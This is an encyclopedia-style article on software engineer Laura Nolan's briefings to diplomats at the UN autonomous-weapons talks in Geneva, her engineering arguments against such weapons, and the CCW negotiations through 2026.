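# Laura Nolan's briefings to diplomats at the UN autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

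## Who Laura Nolan is and when she spoke in Geneva

Laura Nolan is a software engineer in Dublin who left Google in 2018 in protest at the company's part in Project Maven, a US military programme. She then joined the campaign for an international treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision once activated, though states dispute the exact definition. For that campaign she briefed diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva, where governments have discussed such weapons since 2013. Several documents record when and where she appeared, but almost nothing survives of what she said, so her arguments have to come mainly from articles and interviews of the same years.

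Nolan's best-documented appearance was a ninety-minute lunchtime briefing on Wednesday 13 November 2019, in Conference Room XXI of the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), organised it. The Campaign's flyer, *How to Ban Killer Robots, and Why It's Time* (2019), lists four speakers, of whom Nolan was the only software engineer. The others were Bonnie Docherty, a Human Rights Watch researcher who also teaches law at Harvard; Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lead author of a survey of technology companies' views on a ban; and Steve Goose, head of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Marta Kosmyna, the Campaign's representative in Silicon Valley, moderated.

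The organisers wanted to explain the ethical and political reasons for opening treaty negotiations and what a treaty might contain. According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020), the Campaign's own account of that week, the event also introduced a new discussion paper, "Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons". Delegates therefore heard an engineer speak in support of a particular proposal, alongside the people who had drafted or promoted it, at an event that nobody presented as a neutral technical seminar.

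### How the talks work

The briefing took place beside the annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states restrict particular weapons through added protocols, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. In 2016 the CCW states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which began meeting in 2017 (UN Geneva, *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2019). Despite its name, the GGE is open to any CCW state, and most of the people in the room are diplomats, military officers and government lawyers.

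The yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists five subjects on the GGE's 2019 agenda: the challenges to international humanitarian law, how to characterise the weapons, the human element in the use of lethal force, possible military applications, and the options for a response. International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, which includes the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm. The GGE makes recommendations on these subjects, and the annual meeting of CCW states decides whether to adopt them.

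Both bodies work by consensus. A single state can block a decision, according to Ethics and Technology (2019), an NGO that summarised the March 2019 session. This limits what any outside speaker could achieve. An NGO has no vote, and even if it persuades a large majority of governments, one unpersuaded government can prevent a treaty.

NGOs can nonetheless register for the meetings, sit in the room and ask for the floor. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks, keeps a log of statements. Its *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) lists the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as speaking on 27 March 2019, in the same debate as the United States, France and the International Committee of the Red Cross. A floor statement is a short text that one person reads to the whole meeting on an organisation's behalf, usually to report its position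 and news. In August 2019, the Campaign told delegates about its growing membership and a forthcoming PAX report on technology companies (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019).

A side event runs alongside the official session, usually over lunch, and delegates can choose whether to attend. The organisers pick the subject and the speakers, who have much longer to speak than they would in the official session and can often take questions. Nothing said at a side event is part of the negotiation. Side events are hosted by NGOs and by other organisations. For the May 2023 session, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2023) listed events organised by groups of states, the European Union and an Oxford research institute.

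The two formats are also recorded differently. UN Geneva keeps audio of formal sessions with a log of speakers, as its archive page for a March 2019 sitting, *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2019), shows. Side events often have neither. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Advisory* (2018) told journalists that neither the CCW meeting nor the side events would have a live feed, and promised highlights on Twitter instead. Unless someone in the audience writes up a side event, its flyer may be the only record.

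### From Google to the campaign

Nolan taught herself to program in the mid-1990s and took degrees in computer science and software engineering in Dublin. At Google she was a site reliability engineer, helping to keep very large computer systems running. Project Maven aimed to use machine learning to sort video from surveillance drones. In an interview with Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022), she recalled hearing of it in late 2017, when a colleague told her that her team would have to help build "air-gapped" data centres, cut off from outside networks, so that Google could process classified information. By this account, she was expected to work on the infrastructure, not the video analysis. She objected to every senior person she could reach. Other employees organised an open letter, and Google's management responded with a set of AI principles, published in June 2018, which ruled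 out building AI weapons but in her view left ample room for surveillance work. She called this the last straw and resigned. Published accounts differ on some details. According to the Guardian's *Ex-Google worker fears 'killer robots' could cause mass atrocities* (2019), she joined Maven after four years at the company, while Mozilla's introduction to the interview says she spent nine years there in all. A Campaign press notice dates her departure to early 2018, which is hard to reconcile with her explanation that she left over the principles published that June.

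Nolan told Mozilla that the Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, contacted her after she had spoken to The New York Times about Maven, and invited her to talk at the United Nations. The Campaign had launched in 2013. According to its flyers and statements, it grew from 100 member organisations in March 2019 to 113 in August and 130 in November. Its standard is "meaningful human control", meaning that a person understands the situation, has time to judge each attack and can stop it.

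The coalition's members include the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and engineers founded in 2009. Nolan joined ICRAC and appeared under its name in Geneva. ICRAC has no connection with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which also attends the talks. Nolan also led the Campaign's work in Ireland.

### Her appearances in date order

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had brought a technology worker to Geneva before Nolan. In August 2018, some months after the Maven protests, its flyer for *Ethical Concerns Over Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2018) listed Amr Gaber of the Tech Workers Coalition.

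Nolan's first well-attested public appearance for the Campaign was in Berlin on 21 March 2019. Wareham (2020), in *Report on Activities*, says that she and five other campaigners each gave a brief monologue to about 200 people at a public evening there. The programme listed her to speak to fellow campaigners two days later about collaborating with the technology sector. There is no sign that she spoke at the GGE, which opened in Geneva on 25 March, though it would have been natural for her to travel on. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' flyer for its lunchtime event on 26 March, *Public Views on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), names Alena Popova, Thompson Chengeta and Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over military work. An independent write-up, Digital Watch's *Public views on fully autonomous weapons* (2019), confirms the same three speakers. Peter Asaro, ICRAC's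 vice-chair, gave its floor statement at the GGE session.

Before the August 2019 round of talks, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots offered Nolan to journalists as a spokesperson in a Spanish-language notice, *Se necesita un liderazgo decidido para prohibir los robots asesinos* (2019). This suggests that she was in Geneva or at least reachable by telephone, but it does not establish that she addressed any delegates. Asaro again spoke for the group at the informal consultations of 19 August, as ICRAC (2019) notes above the text of the statement. After the talks ended, Nolan gave Benson an interview about them for *A.I. experts say killer robots are the next 'weapons of mass destruction'*, but Benson does not say she was at the meeting.

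In mid-September 2019 The Guardian reported that Nolan had already briefed UN diplomats in New York and Geneva, but it gave no dates or occasions. If the report is right, she had spoken in Geneva at least once before the November event, and the two GGE sessions that year are the obvious candidates. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) covers both sessions and includes ten people from ICRAC, but Nolan is not among them.

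Nolan could have briefed delegates during a session without appearing on the list of registered participants, since O'Sullivan is also missing from it and certainly spoke at the side event of 26 March. Nolan may have spoken at one of the many small or private meetings the Campaign arranges, or she may have come to Geneva on another occasion. The Guardian's claim is plausible and presumably came from Nolan or the Campaign, but no document from the talks confirms it.

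The evidence is much firmer for **13 November 2019**. The official participants list for the annual meeting (United Nations, 2019) includes "Ms. Laura Nolan" under ICRAC, with Chengeta, Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey. Wareham and Kantack include her in the Campaign's delegation of more than two dozen people, who met diplomats from dozens of countries that week. Together with the flyer, these lists leave little doubt that she attended and spoke.

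The available sources don't record what Nolan said. The flyer shows only whom the organisers had booked, and Wareham and Kantack describe the event in a sentence without summarising any of the speeches. No recording, slides or independent write-up like the one for March has surfaced. The closest source is Nolan's article on the Campaign's website, *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots*, which argues against the weapons on engineering grounds. It is reasonable to suppose that her talk in Room XXI drew on the same material, but it would be wrong to quote the article as the text of that talk.

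The only evidence found so far that Nolan appeared at the talks in 2021 is second-hand. In an interview with Angwin (2021), published on 11 September, O'Sullivan said that Nolan "represented tech worker views at the CCW this year". O'Sullivan also relied on Nolan for an account of which countries were supporting and resisting a treaty, which suggests that Nolan had followed the discussions closely. According to the calendar in Reaching Critical Will's *2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2021), the GGE had met only for an online exchange from 28 June to 5 July and a session in Geneva from 3 to 13 August before the interview appeared. Nolan may have taken part remotely even in the August session, since the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework* (2021) describes its members as participating both in person and virtually.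 O'Sullivan did not specify whether Nolan made a floor statement, joined a panel or simply talked to delegates.

On 17 May 2023, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Switzerland and the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom held a side event on unpredictability in autonomous weapons. UNODA lists the organisers but not the speakers, and nothing connects Nolan with the event except that its subject is close to hers. The event does not belong on a list of her appearances without better evidence.

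On **16 November 2023**, six months later, Nolan was listed to speak at an event hosted by Federico Villegas of Argentina, who was chairing that year's annual meeting of the CCW states. The convention's secretariat supported the event. Villegas's invitation, UNODA's *Risks associated with the integration of AI into autonomous weapons systems* (2023), was for a 90-minute lunchtime panel on Microsoft Teams. The annual meeting ran in Geneva from 15 to 17 November, according to the United Nations' *List of participants* (2023), so the panel fell on its second day. The panel was a Geneva event only because it coincided with that meeting, as the speakers and audience met online.

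Of the three panellists, O'Sullivan was to cover the social and commercial incentives behind making and buying AI systems, and Anja Dahlmann, a Berlin researcher on arms control, the danger that faster weapons would speed up escalation between states. Nolan's topic was "complex systems risks heightened by autonomy and AI". That phrase is the most direct evidence of what she planned to tell CCW delegates on any occasion. The Campaign's 2019 flyer had presented her as something of a whistleblower as well as an engineer. The chair's 2023 invitation left out Google and Maven, and described her as an engineer with over twenty years' experience who had recently worked on the reliability of large distributed software systems. Like the flyer, the invitation was written before the event, and no recording or summary of the panel has surfaced.

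No document shows Nolan at a later CCW meeting. ICRAC's website names her as the person who posted several texts, which could be mistaken for her speeches. One is a statement to UN consultations in May 2025, in which the speaker introduces himself as Matthew Breay Bolton. The others are written submissions to the UN Secretary-General from 2024 and 2025, made by ICRAC as a group.

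## Her argument that autonomous weapons cannot be made reliable

Nolan argues that nobody can build an autonomous weapon that behaves predictably in war, for reasons engineers already know from civilian software. She made this argument most fully in her article for technology workers, published in late August 2019, about a week after that summer's Geneva session ended. She added to it in her remarks to Benson after the session, in an interview with The Guardian in mid-September 2019, and in an October 2020 article, *AI Enabled Kill Webs and the Slippery Slope towards Autonomous Weapons Systems*. None of these four sources is a transcript of a Geneva briefing.

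### Why testing cannot find every fault

All software has bugs. Testing cannot find them all because a program's response to an input depends on its state, meaning all the values it holds in memory at that moment, and each extra variable multiplies the number of possible states. Engineers usually deal with this by testing a program just after they start it, when they know its state, but Nolan points out that this does not tell them everything the program might do later.

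She gives no figures, but an invented example shows the scale. Suppose a program has only fifty variables, each of which is either yes or no. It has 2^50 possible states, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and checking a million of them every second would take some 36 years. Real programs have far more variables. But many combinations never occur or make no difference, and engineers can sometimes prove that a program has a certain property without checking every state. The example shows why exhaustive testing is impossible, but not how likely a dangerous fault is.

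Nolan accepts that there are methods for writing safety-critical software, but she argued that research on applying them to autonomous systems was still in its infancy and that the problem "may well be unsolvable". One difficulty is that engineers can only check a program against a specification, and nobody has a complete specification of how a civilian looks to a camera.

The Patriot, a US air and missile defence system, had a fault of the kind she describes during the 1991 Gulf War. The longer its computer ran without a restart, the less precisely it tracked incoming missiles, which a test on a freshly started machine would not have revealed. But Ding (2024), in a study of military software accidents, blames the gap between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software, which better development practices could have narrowed. Technical specialists knew about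 the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long.

### Hacking, deception and unexplained decisions

An enemy will also try to make a weapon fail. Nolan wrote that nobody has ever built a computer system that cannot be hacked, and that attackers had already broken into remotely operated drones and even air-gapped systems. She thought autonomous weapons would be worse because, with nobody directly controlling the weapon, an attacker might change its behaviour without anyone noticing straight away. A drone pilot would probably see that the aircraft had stopped obeying.

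Nolan doesn't discuss one advantage of autonomy: a weapon can work without the radio link that a remotely piloted drone depends on, which an enemy can jam or hijack. Attackers could still tamper with the weapon's software before launch or feed its sensors false signals, and autonomy makes these weaknesses harder to notice.

Nolan expected many autonomous weapons to use AI to recognise their targets. People can fool both image recognition and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. AI also performs worse in surroundings unlike those in its training data. This matters more in war than in most civilian uses because both sides hide, deceive and change tactics, so an army can't collect training data in advance for the battle it will fight.

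Nolan told The Guardian, for example, that a machine flying alone would have to distinguish an 18-year-old combatant from an 18-year-old hunting rabbits, according to Computing's *Autonomous weapons could 'accidentally' start the next world war, warns ex-Google engineer*. Futurism's *Deadly Glitch* reports from the same interview that such a machine might also meet radar signals its designers had not expected. Nolan added that developers could only really test these systems in combat zones. If so, the people living there would be the first to suffer from any faults.

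Even a machine that recognises people correctly has to judge what they are doing. Project Ploughshares' *Why AI-controlled weapons are a bad idea* (2021) recounts the example of surrender, which Nolan used at an online panel that year. Programmers can tell a machine not to attack someone who is surrendering, but they can't prepare it to recognise every form of surrender. A person who is injured or tied up, for instance, cannot raise their arms. Human soldiers make mistakes too, but they can draw on a general understanding of why someone might be behaving oddly.

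Nolan argued that an operator could not catch such errors by asking the machine for its reasons, because modern AI could not give reasons a human would understand and research on "explainable AI" had made no real progress. Liz O'Sullivan, her ICRAC colleague, told Angwin that during her time at a computer-vision company, a system mistook a baby for a bicycle and none of the developers could say why. These points describe the AI of 2019 and depend much more on the date than the points about testing and hacking do.

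### The Patriot and automation bias

Nolan did not think requiring a person to approve each attack would solve the problem, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it. Her example was again the Patriot, whose operators' overconfidence may have contributed to several friendly-fire incidents. She gave this example only a sentence, but the history largely supports her.

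John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, tells that history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army used automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991 because such attacks leave too little time for a person to manage each step. Hawley thinks the Patriot's apparent success made the Army complacent.

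In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. In the first, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and a Patriot unit shot it down. Commanders then kept launchers on standby as a safeguard. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer told the units to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare to fire. Because the units were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once, and its missile hit a US Navy F-18.

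Automation bias explains the first accident better than the second, in which the officer either did not know what mode the units were in or forgot. The Army laboratory team that examined the shootdowns in 2004 blamed designers as well as crews. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the team found "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers had automated functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. A nervous or badly trained operator is therefore only part of the problem, because the job must also be designed so that people can do it.

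### How complex systems fail

UNODA's 2023 invitation listed Nolan's topic as "complex systems risks", which her work on computer outages explains. In a complex system, parts that each work as designed can together cause a serious failure.

Nolan described an example in The VOID's 2023 podcast *Laura Nolan and Control Pain*. On 4 January 2021, part of the network became overloaded at Slack, the messaging company where she then worked. Less work reached the company's servers, which triggered an automatic rule for shutting down surplus servers. The slow network also kept the servers' worker threads busy, which triggered a second rule that requested more new servers than Slack's systems could set up. No engineer who knew about the outage would have shut servers down during it, but the rules had no information about the outage. Nolan had already called the possible interactions between several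 automated systems "impossible to predict" in *What breaks our systems* (2018), an article for engineers.

She also argued on the podcast that small failures are a poor guide to large ones, because the biggest outages have different causes. By contrast, safety specialists have often pictured accidents as a pyramid, with many minor ones below a few disasters, which suggests that preventing the minor ones will also prevent disasters. If Nolan's view also holds for weapons, an army could learn little about the chance of a catastrophe from a long run of successful trials.

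The podcast mentions weapons only in passing, so applying this to a battlefield is an inference. That inference fits her warning to The Guardian that autonomous weapons could accidentally start a "flash war". She presumably meant that opposing systems might react to each other faster than people could intervene.

Her advice to software engineers is in tension with the claim that autonomous weapons can't be made safe, because it describes measures that can make an imperfect system acceptable. She recommends limiting how quickly automation can do damage, showing operators what it is about to do, and giving them a simple way to turn it off. But these measures mostly rely on a person who is watching and can step in, and nobody can do that for a weapon that has lost contact with its operators.

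### What happens when there are many machines

Nolan told The Guardian that the likelihood of a disaster rises in proportion to the number of machines in an area. To test this with another invented example, suppose that each machine has a 0.1% chance of a dangerous failure during an operation, and that failures are independent, meaning that one machine's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. The chance that none of *n* machines fails is then 0.999^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

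| Number of machines | Chance of at least one dangerous failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1% | 0.01 |
| 100 | about 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | about 63% | 1 |

As the fleet grows, the chance of any failure rises almost in proportion at first and then more slowly, because it can't exceed 100%. The average number of failures rises in strict proportion. The results depend heavily on the 0.1% chance of failure for each machine, which is arbitrary. If it were 0.001%, a fleet of 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of any failure.

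The least realistic assumption is that the machines fail independently. Machines of the same model run the same software, so one bug or successful hack could affect all of them. In the extreme case, all 1,000 machines fail together or none does. The chance of any failure then falls from 63% to 0.1%, but a failure means 1,000 dangerous machines at once. If failures were independent, the chance of even ten machines failing in the same operation would be about one in ten million.

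Nolan knew this kind of risk from her day job. The slides for her conference talk *What breaks our systems* (2019) include a remark by the economist Richard Thaler that rare events happen more often than they should because the world is so correlated. They also cover the shipping company Maersk, which turned off its entire global network in 2017 after malware got in through an office computer running vulnerable accounting software. The calculation above omits the further danger that machines may trigger failures in each other, much as Slack's two rules made each other's effects worse.

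### Project Convergence and the 20-second decision

Nolan returned to human approval in her 2020 article, which discusses Project Convergence, a US Army exercise held in the Arizona desert in August and September 2020. She wrote that it lasted three weeks, but according to the Army's own account, *Army Senior Leaders Gather at Yuma to Witness First-Year Outcomes* (Koester, 2020), it lasted six. The Army wanted to connect satellites, drones and ground sensors to whichever weapon was best placed to hit a target.

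Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* describes one demonstration. A satellite spotted an object, and an AI program called Firestorm identified it as an enemy air-defence weapon, prioritised it as a target and recommended a howitzer to destroy it. People became involved only after that, when a commander decided to strike and soldiers fired the gun, less than a minute after the process began.

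General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, said the Army had had "some success" in getting from detection to firing in less than 20 seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*. The defence publication Janes reported that the exercise seemed to have met its goal of cutting the decision-making cycle from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, but that there was a series of misfires.

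Nolan doubted that a person could make a sound decision about a new target in 20 seconds, and the operator gets only part of that time because the 20 seconds cover the whole process. She suspected that operators would just press an "I-believe button" and leave the real decision to the software. She also thought that an organisation trying to shorten the time between finding and destroying a target might not reward anyone for stopping to check. She found nothing in the public reports about how the Army trained operators to understand the system's weaknesses, or how it would give them enough time and context.

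Murray promised that a human would always take part in a lethal decision. This doesn't answer Nolan, since someone can take part without exercising any judgement. But the exercise is also weak evidence of what would happen in war. The targets were mock-ups on a desert range, the technology was a prototype, and a record time in an exercise doesn't oblige commanders to decide that quickly. In principle, an army could use the time AI saves to let commanders think for longer, but the officers running this exercise wanted to use it to fire before the enemy could.

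She also objected to the haste. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, had recommended in 2019 that the military test AI systems thoroughly for a well-defined use, but the Army was pleased to have connected new equipment to a drone without lengthy safety recertification. Murray said programmers were rewriting software every night to fix problems, and he expected the same on future battlefields. Nolan had written in 2018 that a large proportion of failures result directly from changes to a system. Nightly changes are normal in an experiment, but in combat they would leave very little time for testing.

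Nolan accepted that Project Convergence was not quite an autonomous weapon, because a person still made the final decision, but she thought it made further steps toward autonomy more likely. She therefore wanted a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, instead of rules for one technology.

### The ban she wanted and its exemptions

Nolan wanted a treaty banning the development and use of autonomous weapons. She told Benson that all nations should sign it and that the weapons should become taboo, like chemical and biological weapons. She thought governments were wrong to expect a strategic advantage, because the weapons would soon spread to many countries, as drones had.

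She also warned that a despot could use a few engineers and a fleet of machines in place of soldiers who might refuse orders. This argument is separate from the one about reliability and is in tension with it, since a despot would have more use for weapons that worked well. Nolan had moral objections too, which more reliable software would not answer. In her slides for a June 2020 talk, *Why we must ban autonomous weapons*, she asked whether it is acceptable to delegate the authority to kill to a machine at all.

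Nolan told The Guardian that she did not want to ban guided missiles or anti-missile defences, because they are "under full human control and someone is ultimately accountable", as Computing quotes her. But the Patriot is an anti-missile defence, and its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described it as having "automated operations" that a human can override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Hawley calls such a system "de facto fully automated" when its crew is inadequately trained. Exempting the Patriot on the grounds that operators fully control it contradicts Nolan's use of it to show that operators defer to machines.

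O'Sullivan offered Angwin a better defence of the exemption, saying that rocket defences are stationary, do not target individuals, are limited in scope and scale, and are closely supervised. All of these features except the supervision limit the damage even if the crew is not paying attention. But they don't prevent deaths, and New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* records that both men in the Tornado died.

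By 2022 Nolan was describing a two-part approach that deals with the Patriot more consistently. She told Mozilla's Internet Health Report that the campaign wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, and regulation to ensure that other weapons with some autonomy are built and operated safely. A Patriot could then remain legal under strict rules about training and automatic firing. This is compatible with the view of Hawley, who accepts a high degree of automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm human operators, provided that crews are expert and treat the system as fallible.

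A broader objection is that all modern weapons contain imperfect software. If bugs alone justified a ban, it would have to cover the guided missiles that Nolan would allow. In her 2019 article, she says that engineers cannot build a robot that is free of errors and can't be hacked, but no existing weapon meets that standard either. Her argument therefore also has to show that faults in autonomous weapons have worse consequences. A fault in a guided missile may make it miss a target that a person chose, whereas a fault in an autonomous weapon can make it choose the wrong target, and a whole fleet may repeat the mistake before anyone notices.

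That is a good reason to treat autonomous weapons differently, but the difference is one of degree. A stray missile can also kill civilians, and an autonomous weapon that operates for a few minutes in an empty stretch of sea may endanger very few people. It also matters how often people make the same mistakes. In the abstract for a 2022 keynote, *Killer Robots Considered Harmful*, Nolan acknowledged the argument that automation could make targeting more precise and reduce civilian casualties. She replied that highly automated systems have a poor record in complex, high-stakes situations. That claim is easier to defend than the claim that reliable autonomous weapons are impossible, though it would be weaker if the record improved.

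## What governments wanted and what the talks decided

When Nolan spoke in Geneva in November 2019, diplomats at the annual CCW meeting were arguing about how many days the GGE should meet over the next two years, and whether it could "develop" anything or only consider it. Governments that wanted a treaty needed both the meeting time and the permission to "develop" something, and Russia resisted both.

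### The 2019 sessions

Russia alone had forced the GGE to cut its formal meetings for 2019 from ten days to seven, Acheson (2019) writes in *This cannot be kicked down the road any further*. Acheson reports on the talks for Reaching Critical Will and campaigns for a ban. The chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, added three days of informal sessions. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin record in their SIPRI yearbook chapter, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, that these sessions had no interpreters and that France complained this put some delegations at a disadvantage. Acheson writes that Russia stayed away from the informal consultations and then proposed a long list of changes at the August session, some of which would have undone wording that states had already agreed.

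That session ended at 03:08 on 22 August. Its report recommended two more years of discussion and left the number of days and the choice of verb to the November meeting. Acheson's main complaint in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (2019) is that the report never mentioned human control, although most governments supported some version of the idea. The report had also dropped a passage on how biased data could amplify gender and racial bias, although nobody had objected to it. When Ireland and South Africa asked why, they got no answer.

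Acheson blames the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom for the missing phrase. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, who are researchers rather than campaigners, attribute its removal to the US delegation and add that Brazil and Costa Rica criticised the decision. The report referred to "human–machine interaction" instead.

In November almost all states wanted 30 days of meetings over 2020 and 2021. Russia wanted 20, citing the CCW's poor finances. They settled on ten days in 2020 and between ten and 20 in 2021. Russia had also argued that the GGE had no right to change its own mandate before the 2021 Review Conference, a larger meeting that CCW states hold every five years. It lost that argument, and the new mandate covered the "consideration, clarification, and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework".

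The phrase is deliberately ambiguous. Supporters of a ban could take "framework" to mean a treaty, while other governments could take it to mean political guidelines or something weaker. The US delegation had objected to an earlier version in August because it thought the wording could only mean a treaty. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin do not mention Nolan or the side event in their account of the November bargaining.

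### The eleven guiding principles

The same meeting adopted eleven guiding principles. The GGE had agreed ten of them in 2018 as "possible" principles. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added a principle on human–machine interaction.

Several principles restate existing duties. International humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states must check whether a new weapon would be illegal before they adopt it. Others concern engineering. States should consider safeguards against hacking and false data, and should assess and reduce risks during design and testing. Under the remaining principles, policy should not, for example, hamper peaceful uses of the technology, and states should consider how the technology might help armies obey the law.

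None of this forbids any weapon. Under the new principle, human–machine interaction should ensure that weapons comply with the law, but it "may take various forms" and happen at any stage of a weapon's life. A government could therefore argue that decisions by designers and commanders are enough, even if nobody reviews the individual attack. Australia presented something close to this in 2019 as its "system of control", which runs from design and training through to use.

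The principle on hacking covers a danger that Nolan stressed. The GGE wrote it in 2018, before her first firmly recorded CCW meeting in November 2019, so none of her documented appearances can have been its source. States agreed to consider safeguards, but Nolan argued that none would be good enough.

### Who wanted a ban

On 20 August 2019, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 28 states in favour of a ban. Jordan became the 29th during that week's session, and the count had reached 30 by the November meeting. About a dozen states opposed any new law, including Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States. A large group of other states wanted some new legal rules but had not endorsed a ban.

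China's position is hard to classify. In April 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In a working paper that month, it defined these weapons narrowly, as ones that could not be stopped once started and could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. A ban on these terms would have let China keep any weapon that could be switched off.

### The case against new law

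The United States argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. That law forbids armies from using a weapon if they can't avoid hitting civilians indiscriminately with it, whether a person or a computer picks the targets. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat the law or forbid weapons that an army could use lawfully.

The United States also argued that such a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. In a March 2018 working paper on humanitarian benefits, it gave examples of autonomy that already protects people or could. Munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves so that they don't endanger people for years after a war. Software can help commanders see where civilians are, and a weapon that homes in on its target can land closer to it than an unguided shell. An army that sends a machine forward may also be able to hold its fire for longer, because its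 soldiers aren't in danger.

The US objection to "human control" was substantive. Its delegation preferred "human judgment", the term in a Pentagon directive that requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In another working paper, from August 2018, it explained the difference with an operator who controls every part of a weapon but exercises hardly any judgement, reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever strike it recommends. Nolan made the same point with her "I-believe button", but she wanted a treaty to require meaningful control, whereas the United States concluded that a fixed standard of control was the wrong test. The weakness of the US alternative is that "appropriate" lets each army decide how much judgement is enough.

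The United States was still making this case in 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, summarises a US paper of 4 November that year. The United States preferred a non-binding text because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, and it argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

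Russia shared the view that existing law is enough and that autonomy could make attacks more precise. Its more distinctive claim was that autonomy is not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons, and it frustrated other delegations by repeating this late at night in August 2019. Acheson called the claim "rather surreal", but there is an argument behind it, since many weapons already in service are highly autonomous and Russia did not think this was necessarily a problem. In 2018 it had proposed that the GGE discuss only future weapons with advanced artificial intelligence. A treaty covering every weapon with autonomy would have to deal with existing missile defences, which is the difficulty Nolan met when she tried to exempt them.

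Limiting the talks to future weapons has since become harder to defend. By November 2026 diplomats were meeting amid alarm about the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published by Geo News.

### The political declaration

France and Germany proposed a compromise in which states would sign a legally non-binding political declaration and might later turn the guiding principles into a code of conduct. Portugal suggested a document setting out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, modelled on the Montreux Document of 2008, which does this for private military companies. Argentina and others wanted states to improve their legal reviews of new weapons and share more information about them.

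A declaration was attractive because military powers might sign it. But it would have left a state free to change its mind, and even the compromise camp disagreed about what it should contain. France refused to have the phrase "human control" in the GGE's report, although its own armed forces minister had used it approvingly that year. Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg looked for other terms that everyone could accept.

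### The rolling text

In 2019 the Campaign and several delegations warned that they might take the subject elsewhere if the GGE had not made major progress by 2021. It had not, and Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* quotes the chair's admission that the group could not agree on a report for that December's Review Conference. The conference kept the GGE going anyway. Its new task was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", with the CCW's existing protocols as one example to consider (UN, 2022).

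In November 2023, the month of Nolan's online panel, states gave the GGE the more specific task of writing "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", that is, drafting the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* explains that this was the GGE's first three-year mandate, running to the end of 2026, and that states hoped the group would finish a year early.

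The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of comments. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024 to September 2025. The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that armies could not use lawfully and regulate the rest. Nolan had described the Campaign's aims in similar terms in 2022, but many governments and the ICRC were already arguing for this two-part structure, so the resemblance is not evidence that she influenced the draft.

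On the oldest dispute, the chair proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which included both the United States' preferred term, "judgement", and the campaigners', "control". The qualifier "context-appropriate" let each side keep its own view of how much judgement or control a person must exercise.

In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026 support for this position had grown to more than 70 states, including 66 CCW members, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 were just over half of the convention's 128 members, but the GGE still needed consensus.

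### The General Assembly votes

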